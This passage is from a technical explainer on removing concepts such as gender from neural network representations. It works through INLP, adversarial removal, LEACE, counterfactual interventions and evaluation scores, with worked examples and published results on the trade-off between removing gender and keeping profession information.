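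The example also shows why a stricter test for leftover gender can make the edit worse. The correct edit would set the second coordinate to zero. Everyone would then be at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the profession classifier would still be right about all six. But a new probe could predict "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons and be right about four of the six. INLP stops only when no probe beats chance, so it would continue past the correct edit and delete profession.

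The *predictive correlation*, written κ, is the share of people whose two labels agree, where "nurse" is paired with "woman" and "surgeon" with "man". In this example, it is four in six. For two binary labels, κ = 0.5 means knowing one label doesn't help predict the other, and κ = 1 means they always agree. Kumar and colleagues use κ as a practical stand-in for assumption 3, which can't be checked without knowing which features belong to which concept.

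### Removing a concept that a classifier doesn't use

The theorem doesn't quantify the damage in a real network, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. It is usually hard to tell whether INLP has removed the right features, because nobody knows which features the classifier was using. They avoided this problem by starting with classifiers that had no opportunity to learn the concept. Removing the concept should leave such a "clean" classifier's predictions unchanged, so any drop in accuracy must be a side effect.

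They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words, such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |

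Twitter-PAN16 is the only dataset about gender. Its labels cover 436 users, and people assigned them by looking at the names and photographs on the users' LinkedIn profiles. The race labels in Twitter-AAE are a rough proxy based on the tweets' words and location. In Synthetic-Text, each sentence is ten random words, either all numbers or all non-numbers, and the researchers lengthened sentences by adding the word "pad" ten times.

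To get clean classifiers for the three real datasets, they trained only on examples with one value of the concept: sentence pairs without negation words, tweets by women, and tweets labelled as written by white authors. Then they froze the classifier and ran 20 rounds of INLP on data with κ ranging from 0.5 to 0.99. These 2022 experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, as the encoder for the real datasets. For Synthetic-Text, the encoder was a sum of GloVe word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. Both encoders are far smaller and simpler than current language models.

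On MultiNLI, accuracy on the main task fell to chance (50%) for every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. When the labels were unrelated (κ = 0.5), accuracy on the real datasets did not collapse, which is good evidence that the correlation caused the drop rather than the 20 projections themselves.

The probes' accuracy also supports this. With κ = 0.5, a probe was right only half the time, so the clean representations seem to have contained nothing about the concept that a linear probe could use. As κ rose, so did the probe's accuracy, even though the concept itself was no easier to find. The probe must therefore have been using main-task features, which INLP deleted. A researcher who saw only the higher accuracy would conclude that the network encodes the concept.

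On Synthetic-Text, unlike the other datasets, accuracy eventually fell to chance even at κ = 0.5, though it fell faster at higher values. The correlation can't explain the collapse at 0.5, but the second part of the theorem might, since repeated projection can destroy a representation regardless of which features the probe uses. On the real datasets, the vectors became shorter but never shrank to zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because RoBERTa also encodes many features unrelated to either label, which INLP does not remove.

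Freezing the classifier makes the test harsher than uses of INLP that retrain the last layer after the edit. When Kumar and colleagues retrained that layer after every projection on three of their datasets, the losses were smaller but still exceeded 20% for κ above 0.8.

### Stopping early

The worked example suggests that stopping INLP as soon as the main task starts to suffer may not be a sufficient precaution, because the first projection already made the classifier depend on gender. Synthetic-Text can be used to check whether this also happens in a trained classifier, because the length of its sentences, unlike the gender of a tweet's author, is easy to change without changing anything else. The researchers added or removed the padding and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed, a quantity they call ΔProb.

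With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at the seventh projection. By then ΔProb had risen to about 25%, although the original classifier had not used length. Stopping there would have left a classifier that relied more on the concept than the original did. When the last layer was retrained each time, accuracy first dropped at the ninth projection, and ΔProb was about 10%.

Image classifiers show some evidence of the same mixing. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) tried to remove information about the background from a network that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training pictures, most landbirds were on land and most waterbirds on water. After removal with INLP, RLACE or LEACE, the classifier did much worse on these common combinations than on the rare ones. In one picture,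 the water in the background made it call a waterbird a landbird. The six-person example showed the same pattern, as the projection ruined the answers for female nurses and male surgeons but kept those for the male nurse and the female surgeon. Holstege and colleagues conjecture that mixed features cause the pattern in their classifier.

### A false positive for amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes a concept and treats a drop in performance as a sign that the model used it. The clean classifiers did not use the concept, but their performance dropped anyway. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that they did.

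They looked only at the drop and did not apply the method's two controls, which probably wouldn't have helped. Deleting 20 random directions from a 768-entry RoBERTa vector would probably do little harm, so the targeted removal would look more harmful than the random one and pass that check. Giving the concept label back wouldn't expose the error either, since at κ = 0.9 that label alone predicts the main-task label 90% of the time.

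Holstege and colleagues repeated the clean-classifier test with BERT and more methods. They trained BERT on MultiNLI pairs in which the second sentence never ended in "!!", then removed the concept "ends in !!" using data where it correlated with contradiction. INLP, RLACE and LEACE all harmed main-task performance more as the correlation rose. LEACE computes its edit from a formula and does not train a probe, so the problem extends beyond the cases the lemma covers. All three methods aim to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the concept label. If main-task features predict that label, a method has to weaken those features too.

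### The spuriousness score

ΔProb requires texts in which researchers can change the concept at will, which rules out most real data. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a second measure that needs only labels. They divide the examples into a majority group, where the two labels agree in the usual way (female nurses and male surgeons), and a minority group, where they don't (male nurses and female surgeons). A classifier that relies on gender should do badly on the minority group. The *spuriousness score* of a classifier f compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

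ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|

For example, if a clean classifier, trained on data with a single value of the concept, gets 90% of the minority group right and the classifier after ablation gets 60%, the score is |1 − 60/90| ≈ 0.33. A score of 0 means the two do equally well. A probe's score works the same way, with the roles of the two labels swapped. On Synthetic-Text, INLP's probes scored close to the maximum of 1, which fits the claim that they relied heavily on main-task features.

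On Synthetic-Text, the score correlated with ΔProb at 0.83 and 0.95, depending on how many labels the researchers had randomly flipped. This is encouraging but rather thin support, since the reported significance levels correspond to only about six data points per correlation.

The score can also mislead in two ways. First, it can be high because the classifier is damaged in general, not because it relies on the concept. A classifier reduced to guessing at random gets 50% of the minority group right, which gives |1 − 50/90| ≈ 0.44 even though it ignores gender. Second, the score can be low despite reliance that runs against the usual correlation. In the six-person example, the classifier is still right about both members of the minority group after the projection, so its score is 0, although every decision it makes follows gender. Accuracy on the majority group would reveal the problem in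 both cases.

### Training the encoder against a probe

INLP edits a finished representation. *Adversarial removal* instead trains the encoder so that the concept never gets into the representation, or leaves it during training. A probe c_g learns to predict gender from the encoder's output h(x), while the encoder and the profession classifier cₘ are trained to minimise

L(cₘ(h(x)), yₘ) − L(c_g(h(x)), y_g)

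where L is the loss, yₘ the profession label and y_g the gender label. The first term rewards good predictions of profession and the second rewards making the probe fail.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can fail too. They consider a trainable layer on top of frozen, disentangled features, and show that the profession classifier depends on only one number in the layer's output. Suppose this number is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons. A linear probe on it can use only the sign, so its accuracy on gender stays the same as long as no one's sign changes. The layer can therefore add some gender information to the number without raising the probe's accuracy. If the borderline nurses are women and the borderline surgeons are men, this moves them further from zero and gives the profession classifier a larger margin. With further assumptions about how strongly gender features predict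 profession at the margin, adding gender information also improves the combined objective, so training would move away from a clean encoder even if it started with one.

The researchers trained RoBERTa and its classifiers together, and chose the strength of the adversarial term that removed the concept best. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower spuriousness score than ordinary training at every κ, but the score was still well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. On Synthetic-Text, ordinary training gave a score of zero. Adversarial training also gave zero when all labels were correct, but gave higher scores when the researchers randomly flipped 10% or 30% of the labels.

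Adversarial training also raised the spuriousness score when it started from clean classifiers, on both MultiNLI and Synthetic-Text, so it introduced a dependence that had not been there. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the problem on Synthetic-Text.

On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training levelled off at about κ rather than falling to 50%. Perfect removal would give the same result, because a probe can still guess the concept from main-task features and be right in a fraction κ of cases. But the spuriousness scores show that the removal was far from perfect. An accuracy of κ is therefore compatible with both successful and failed removal. An accuracy of 50% would mean that main-task information had been removed too.

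### How far the argument reaches

The theorems apply only to binary labels, linear classifiers and an encoder that is either fixed or changes only in one added linear layer. They also assume max-margin training. Most probes use a logistic loss, which approaches the max-margin solution on separable data only if training continues indefinitely, so a probe whose training stops early may tilt less or differently. The lemma establishes only that the weight on profession is not zero, so in principle it could be too small to matter.

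The assumption of disentangled features is less restrictive than it looks, because such features make a clean probe easier to learn. Real networks often mix concepts from the start, which gives a probe more ways to pick up the wrong one. Losses were still large in the experiments, which dropped the restrictive assumptions, including max-margin training. The size of the effect for other encoders and concepts remains unknown, because the main tests cover two encoders, each dataset has a few thousand training examples, and only one dataset is about gender.

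Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways. Canby and colleagues object that the evidence covers only linear removal. Other methods are designed to avoid harming performance on the main task, including those in Holstege and colleagues' work and in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025).

Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and training the classifier to represent both texts in a pair alike. With good pairs, this shouldn't remove features of the main task. But someone has to write pairs that cover every way the concept appears in a text, which is hard to do for gender in a biography.

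The original INLP experiments on biographies included an easier precaution, which was to train each probe on people from only one profession. In the six-person example, the profession coordinate is 1 for all three nurses, so it can't help predict gender among them, and the best probe uses only the gender coordinate. Kumar and colleagues' INLP experiments didn't include this step, so their results may overstate the damage INLP does when researchers take it. The precaution protects only labelled properties, though, so INLP could still remove information about nurses' specialities if these aren't labelled.

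## If a classifier can no longer find gender, has gender been removed?

Training a new probe on the edited vectors can mislead in two ways. The probe may miss gender that remains in a form it cannot use, or it may predict gender from profession better than chance, even if the ablation removed exactly what it should have.

### Gender that the probe misses

Suppose two coordinates encode gender jointly, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average position, (0, 0), and neither coordinate predicts gender by itself. A linear probe trained as usual to minimise its average loss gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. A line drawn by hand could get three of the four points right, but its average loss would be higher. A probe that multiplies the two coordinates is always right, because the product is 1 for women and −1 for men.

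Methods designed to defeat linear probes can leave gender in forms like this, so researchers also test with nonlinear ones. *MANCE* (2026), which introduces a newer removal method, trains a new two-layer neural network as a probe and compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. When selecting settings, it penalises accuracy below that baseline as well as above it, because anyone could reverse the answers of a probe that is reliably wrong. By the paper's definition, a score near the baseline means only that this probe can't recover the concept.

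Different probes can give different results on the same vectors. The main results in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* come from a five-layer network, and the researchers checked them with three other probes. On the biographies, where always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time, a four-layer network reached 55.6%, a support vector machine 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%. On a set of tweets where the concept was the author's race and the baseline was 50.1%, the four-layer network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, so the network's gain over the baseline was less than half the classifier's. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* therefore reports the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. This is a better test, but it still gives only a minimum for how much information is left.

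### A probe that uses profession

Now take 1,000 people, half of them women, where 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 100 |
| Men | 100 | 400 |

Suppose an ablation deletes every direct trace of gender but leaves profession intact. A new probe can then guess gender from profession, as in the example with six people. It guesses correctly for 400 women and 400 men, which is 80% of the 1,000 people.

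A probe can have the same accuracy after a failed removal, as it did after adversarial training on MultiNLI. A probe with accuracy above 80% must be using something besides the profession labels, but that could still be an unlabelled correlate of gender, such as a surgeon's speciality.

### The cost of making profession independent of gender

A researcher could require that no probe of any kind beat 50%. The edited vectors would then need to have the same distribution for women and men, so any profession classifier that uses them would label the same share, q, of both groups as nurses.

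Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of the women and at least |q − 0.2| of the men. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, whatever q is. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is half the sum, or at least 30%. So no classifier can predict profession with more than 70% accuracy.

| Share labelled as nurses | Fewest errors among women | Fewest errors among men | Highest possible accuracy |
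|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 70% |
| 80% | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| 100% | 100 | 400 | 50% |

This is an instance of a theorem by Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They consider a task with two possible answers and a classifier that gives each answer equally often in both groups, a condition called demographic parity. They prove that

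Err(women) + Err(men) ≥ |share of nurses among women − share of nurses among men|

The bound holds for every encoder and every classifier, so a better removal method can't avoid it. It doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 900 of the 1,000 people were women, a classifier could be right about all the women, wrong about 60 of the 100 men, and still have an overall accuracy of 94%.

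Zhao and Gordon's bound also covers incomplete removal, where it shrinks by the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors. This distance is the largest difference, over all regions of the space, between the share of women's vectors and the share of men's vectors that fall in the region. With equally large groups, the best possible gender probe has an accuracy of 50% plus half that distance. In the example, profession accuracy can therefore exceed the best probe's accuracy by at most 20 points, so the limit for profession is 70% if the best probe reaches 50%, and 80% if it reaches 60%. Perfect profession accuracy requires vectors from which some probe can predict gender at least 80% of the time.

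The rule can also expose a weak probe. Suppose a gender probe scores 50% after an ablation, but a profession classifier still scores 79%. Then some other gender probe must reach at least 59%, such as the profession classifier itself with "nurse" read as "woman".

Reaching the 70% limit requires an edit that treats women and men differently. For instance, it could leave the women's vectors alone and make 300 of the 400 male surgeons look like nurses, so that 80% of each group look like nurses. If earlier steps have already deleted every direct trace of gender, an edit has to treat male and female surgeons alike. It can make the vectors independent of gender only by deleting profession completely, which reduces profession accuracy to 50%. Full independence is a legitimate aim for someone who wants to prevent a classifier from favouring one group, but it is different from removing gender and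 leaving everything else as it was.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census data from 1994, where the task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. This was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, so under exact parity the two error rates must add up to at least 0.197. They trained a network with adversarial removal at four strengths:

| Strength of removal | Gap between men and women in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates |
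|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Errors rose as the gap shrank, as the theory predicts. But the sum was above 0.197 even without any removal, so the bound doesn't explain the size of the losses. The step from 5 to 50 increased the errors by 0.065 and reduced the gap by only 0.004, so most of that increase looks avoidable.

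The same distinction matters for the biographies. *Obliviator* removed gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession, while the loss with BERT was larger. The paper concludes that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. But men and women in the dataset tend to have different professions, so any representation that is fully independent of gender must lose some accuracy on profession, however good the model is. The paper's conclusion can be true only of the loss beyond that minimum.

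### Correlational and counterfactual information

If a correct ablation can leave a probe at 80%, researchers need a measure that doesn't count profession as leftover gender. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, propose one and explain it with a toy example about grammatical number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". One coordinate of a two-dimensional representation encodes whether the next verb is singular or plural. The other encodes which verb it is. In this imaginary language, people use "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural:

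| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Plural | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The correct ablation sets the number coordinate to zero. The other coordinate still reveals the number, because "go" is always singular. Measured in the ordinary way, the edited vectors contain 0.88 bits of information about number, the same amount as before the edit. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb's identity too. In the 1,000-person example, a representation that contains only profession has about 0.28 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 1.

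This ordinary measure is *correlational* information. It covers everything that someone could infer about the concept from the vectors as they occur. *Counterfactual* information is what remains after breaking the correlation between the two parts of the representation:

1. Split each vector into a concept part, which the ablation removes, and the rest.
2. Combine the rest with concept parts drawn at random from other contexts.
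3. Have the language model predict the next word from these new vectors.
4. Measure how much the rest still reveals about the concept value of the predicted word.

In the toy example, the "go" and "walk" parts now each come with a singular part 70% of the time and a plural part 30% of the time. Knowing the verb no longer helps predict its number, so the counterfactual information is zero and the correct ablation gets a perfect score.

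Step 3 makes the measure depend on how the model uses its vectors, so it needs no separate probe. If signs of nursing occur together with signs of being a woman but don't affect the model's choice of pronoun, they contain no counterfactual information about gender. They do contain it if they make the model more likely to write "she". The measure thus distinguishes a correlation in the data from a stereotype that the model acts on, which an ordinary probe can't do.

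Guerner and colleagues applied LEACE, the formula-based removal method, to older and fairly small language models. The table shows how much of the information about two grammatical concepts it removed:

| Concept | Model | Correlational information removed | Counterfactual information removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of English verbs | GPT-2 Large | 69% | 78% |
| Number of English verbs | Llama 2 | 75% | 76% |
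| Gender of French adjectives | French GPT-2 | 49% | 57% |

They also tested ablation on restaurant reviews, where the concepts were whether a review was positive or negative about the food, service, noise and ambience. For these concepts the two measures often differed much more. In one case with GPT-2, LEACE removed only 27% of the correlational information but 74% of the counterfactual information. That ablation would have failed a conventional test, although it removed most of the information the model used.

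On average, LEACE removed only 64% of the counterfactual information. The direction it deleted by itself contained only half of the information about the concept. The experiment could not determine whether LEACE had picked a direction distorted by correlations or whether the models encode part of the concept nonlinearly. The results may also reflect a difference in data, because LEACE was fitted to sentences written by people but measured on text generated by the models.

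The French result is the closest to gender, but it concerns agreement between adjectives and nouns, as in "français" and "française", not the gender of people. It is also the weakest of the three grammatical results, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the French model being smaller and trained on less data. Optimising their measure directly would require too much computation, so it isn't yet a practical goal for a removal method.

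### Scoring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues still use probes but train them differently. They score an intervention with *validation probes*, which play no part in the intervention. They train these probes on separate, unedited vectors, choosing examples in which the target concept and the control concept are unrelated. With the 1,000 people, this would mean keeping 100 from each of the four cells and discarding the other 600. Among the remaining 400, profession doesn't help a probe predict gender. If a probe trained on them still detects gender after an ablation, profession is a much less likely explanation. Balancing the examples this way works only for concepts that someone has labelled.

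A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a concept. To compare the probabilities it gives with the ideal ones, the researchers use the total variation distance δ. For a concept with two values, this is just the difference between the two probabilities of the first value. They define three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness of a counterfactual intervention: c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*), where P̂ is the probe's output after the edit and P* gives the new value a probability of 1.
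- Completeness of a removal: c = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P̂, P*), where k is the number of possible values and P* makes them all equally likely.
- Selectivity: s = 1 − δ(P̂ⱼ, Pⱼ)/m, where Pⱼ and P̂ⱼ are the probabilities for the control concept before and after the edit, and m is the largest change that was possible.

An intervention's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2cs/(c + s).

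Suppose that after an attempt to remove gender, the probe gives a 90% probability that someone is a woman. This is 0.4 away from 50%, so completeness is 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2. If the same edit changes the probability that she is a nurse from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The reliability is then about 0.32. If a counterfactual intervention instead led the probe to give a 90% probability that she is a man, with the same effect on profession, completeness would be 0.9 and reliability about 0.82.

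### Changing a concept instead of removing it

Canby and colleagues compared six interventions. Two of them, INLP and RLACE, remove the concept. The other four change it to its opposite value.

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but after projecting out their directions, it moves the vector to the opposite side from where it started. In the earlier INLP example, the probe's direction was w = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector x = (2, 1) had a probe score of 2. INLP changes the vector to (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. AlterRep then subtracts a further multiple of w. If it subtracts 2w, the result is (−0.4, −2.2), which has a score of −2, as far from 0 as the original score. A setting α controls the size of this second step.

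The remaining three are *gradient-based interventions*, which use techniques developed to fool image classifiers. They train a small neural network as a probe and calculate how each entry of the vector affects the probe's output. Then they move each entry in whichever direction makes the probe more likely to predict the new value, but by no more than a limit ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps. AutoAttack combines several such procedures.

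The experiment was about subject–verb agreement in BERT. Given "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the model has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target concept was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the control concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), if it wasn't the subject. The sentences came from Wikipedia, with about 305,000 in the test set. On unedited vectors from BERT's last layer, the validation probes were right 99.4% of the time about the subject and 88.4% about the other noun. The table gives the results for that layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

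| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

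No method did well on both criteria in every layer. The gradient-based interventions were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output. The best balance between the two criteria came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly all layers.

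Canby and colleagues base their reply to Kumar and colleagues and other critics on these results. Those critics tested only linear removal, and Canby and colleagues say the most serious problems generally don't affect counterfactual interventions. Their best evidence is the comparison between INLP and AlterRep, because the two use the same probes but differ greatly in reliability.

They explain the difference by whether the edited vector resembles one from a real sentence. Changing "boy" from singular to plural can produce a vector like that of a real sentence with "boys". No English sentence has a subject without a number, so a vector with number removed may be unlike anything the network has processed.

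*Walk the Talk?* (2025), a paper on the explanations that language models give for their answers, offers another reason to prefer changing a concept rather than deleting it, in this case when editing the text itself. If someone deletes a person's race from a question but leaves the name, the model may infer the race from the name. If the text states a different race, the model may use that instead. Similarly, if the text no longer mentions a nurse's gender, the model might infer it from the occupation.

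### How far the reply reaches

Removal scores low on completeness partly because of how Canby and colleagues measure it. Suppose an ablation replaces every vector with the same constant. Nothing about the subject is left, but the validation probe still has to output a prediction. About 70% of the subjects in the data are singular. If the probe outputs 70% singular for every sentence, completeness is only 0.6, and if it always outputs 90% singular, completeness is 0.2. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information is still there. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the probes were never trained on such vectors, and consider this a problem with removal itself. That is reasonable when the aim is to interpret a network, because the network's later layers weren't trained on such vectors either, but the score is the wrong test for someone who wants a representation without gender.

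They also found that more reliable interventions changed BERT's behaviour more. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but with AlterRep it chose the wrong form in nearly every case. Part of the difference between methods comes from their aims, because a perfect removal should only make the model guess, while a perfect counterfactual intervention should reverse its answer.

A more serious limitation is that the two concepts in this experiment are only weakly related. In the test sentences with a noun between subject and verb, the subject is more often singular than plural whether that noun is singular (31,000 to 10,000) or plural (5,000 to 4,000), so knowing whether the noun is singular or plural doesn't change the best guess about the subject. For the 1,000 people, by contrast, knowing someone's profession raises the accuracy of guessing their gender from 50% to 80%.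 Kumar and colleagues saw the worst damage when the labels were correlated, and this experiment barely tests that condition.

AlterRep will probably have trouble under such a correlation, because it takes its directions from INLP. In the earlier example with six people, the best gender probe used the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights profession and gender equally. If AlterRep moves female nurse A's vector from (1, 1) to the same distance on the other side of the probe's boundary, it ends up at (−1, −1), the vector of male surgeon A, so the edit has changed profession along with gender. Its completeness would be perfect, and only a check on profession would reveal the error.

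Tests on other models also suggest that the advantage is less general. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to sentences from the same collection. AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.49 in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. For FGSM, the figures were 0.42 and 0.61, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the model. The paper's own method, which uses no probe and edits the vector until the model gives the other verb form a higher probability, reached 0.87 and 0.89. The paper tested no removal methods, so its results don't show whether these would do worse in the newer models.

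They did include a test on gender, with sentences such as "John walked because", which the model has to continue with "he" or "she". In Llama, all four methods had a reliability of at least 0.97. But the control concept was the type of the most recent preposition in the text, and selectivity was 1 for every method in both models. A preposition has little to do with gender, so this was an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the edits would have left profession intact.

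Changing someone's gender in a text is also less clear-cut than changing the number of a noun. In one example, Khorasani and colleagues changed "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model's next sentence began with "She", but the person with the bag was still "the boy".

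## Can a better removal method separate gender from profession?

Newer removal methods do less damage to profession information than INLP and RLACE, but they still have problems when gender and profession are strongly correlated. Of the three covered in this section, LEACE moves the vectors as little as possible, SPLICE also keeps the information that predicts a task chosen in advance, and MANCE keeps the edited vectors close to those that real inputs produce.

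### LEACE: the smallest edit that defeats linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure in *LEACE* (2023). The method relies on a theorem about linear guardedness, which they define by average loss instead of accuracy. They proved that vectors are linearly guarded for gender exactly when women's and men's vectors have the same average, or equivalently, when every entry has zero covariance with the gender label.

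Half of the proof relies on the usual losses being convex, which means that a linear classifier's average loss over all women is at least as high as its loss on the average of the women's vectors. The same is true for men. If the two averages are the same point, the classifier can do no better than a constant guess that gives everyone its answer for that point.

A removal method therefore only has to bring the two averages together. Let s be the list of covariances between the entries of x and the gender label, and assume that the vectors average zero. A linear edit P makes the vectors linearly guarded if and only if Ps = 0. Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared distance between the old and new vectors. For a concept with two values, the general formula reduces to

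Px = x − s · (sᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. With no probe to train, LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE on the biographies.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ accounts for correlations between the entries. Suppose a vector has two entries, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Only the first entry covaries with gender. An ordinary projection sets the first entry to 0, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with half of the second entry, which is the best linear estimate of the first entry from the second. The result also has no covariance with gender, but the average squared change is 0.75.

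On BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158. Giving men and women the same average vector evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat them equally well.

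LEACE works best when the concept to remove is mostly unrelated to the content to keep. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used it to remove a document's language or source from its vector, so that searches would match documents by topic. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 18% to 83%. But they note that the projection can distort content that depends on the erased attribute, as profession depends on gender in the biographies.

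### What LEACE leaves behind

The 1,000 people from the previous section, of whom 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, show what can go wrong. Suppose their vectors are as follows:

| Group | People | Vector | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 400 | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Male nurses | 100 | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Female surgeons | 100 | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Male surgeons | 400 | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

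These vectors are *whitened*, meaning that each entry has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two entries don't correlate. If we code gender as 1 for women and 0 for men, and profession as 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, the covariance with gender is (0.5, 0) and the covariance with profession is (0.3, 0.4). For whitened data, LEACE deletes the direction of the gender covariance, which here is the first entry. The second entry averages 0 for both women (0.8 · 0.5 − 0.2 · 2) and men, so the vectors are linearly guarded. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman.

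Yet probes can still recover gender. All female nurses are at 0.5 and all male nurses are at 2, so a linear probe trained only on nurses can tell them apart perfectly. A single nonlinear probe can do the same for all 1,000 people.

The reason is that LEACE deletes the difference between the average woman and the average man, and that difference partly reflects profession. Changing a person's gender while keeping their profession would move them in a different direction, (0.8, −0.6). Deleting that direction puts every nurse at (0.6, 0.8) and every surgeon at (−0.6, −0.8), which removes gender and leaves profession intact. This edit is better than LEACE's, but it fails the test of linear guardedness that LEACE passes, because a linear classifier can still predict gender from profession.

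### How much does a model use parts of speech?

The choice of removal method also affects conclusions about which layers of a model use a concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on BERT, removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left enough of this information for a probe to beat the baseline, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage to word prediction was greatest in layer 6 with INLP but in layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8.

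They then removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the edits to the layers before it. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also guarantees linear guardedness but uses an ordinary projection that ignores correlations between entries. The table shows how many bits four of the seven models needed per byte of text, a number that rises as predictions get worse:

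| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Baseline: token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, the increase was about two and a half times as large with SAL (2.55) as with LEACE (1.04). Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech. The usual control, removing random directions, would not have revealed this, because it did almost no harm and both methods pass that check easily.

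LEACE may overestimate the effect too. The baseline in the last row predicts tokens by how often each one occurs, regardless of context. A model that had lost only parts of speech should do at least as well, but three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE, so some of the damage must have another cause.

If removing gender makes a model perform worse, the size of the drop depends on both the model and the removal method, so a claim about how much the model uses gender needs to name the method. If the drop shrinks when researchers switch to a more careful method, part of the original drop was a side effect of the first method.

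### SPLICE: keeping what predicts profession

LEACE minimises the distance that vectors move, whether or not a direction matters for profession. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add a condition to protect the main task. Let t be the covariance between the vectors and the profession label. Their method, SPLICE, requires both

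Ps = 0 and Pt = t

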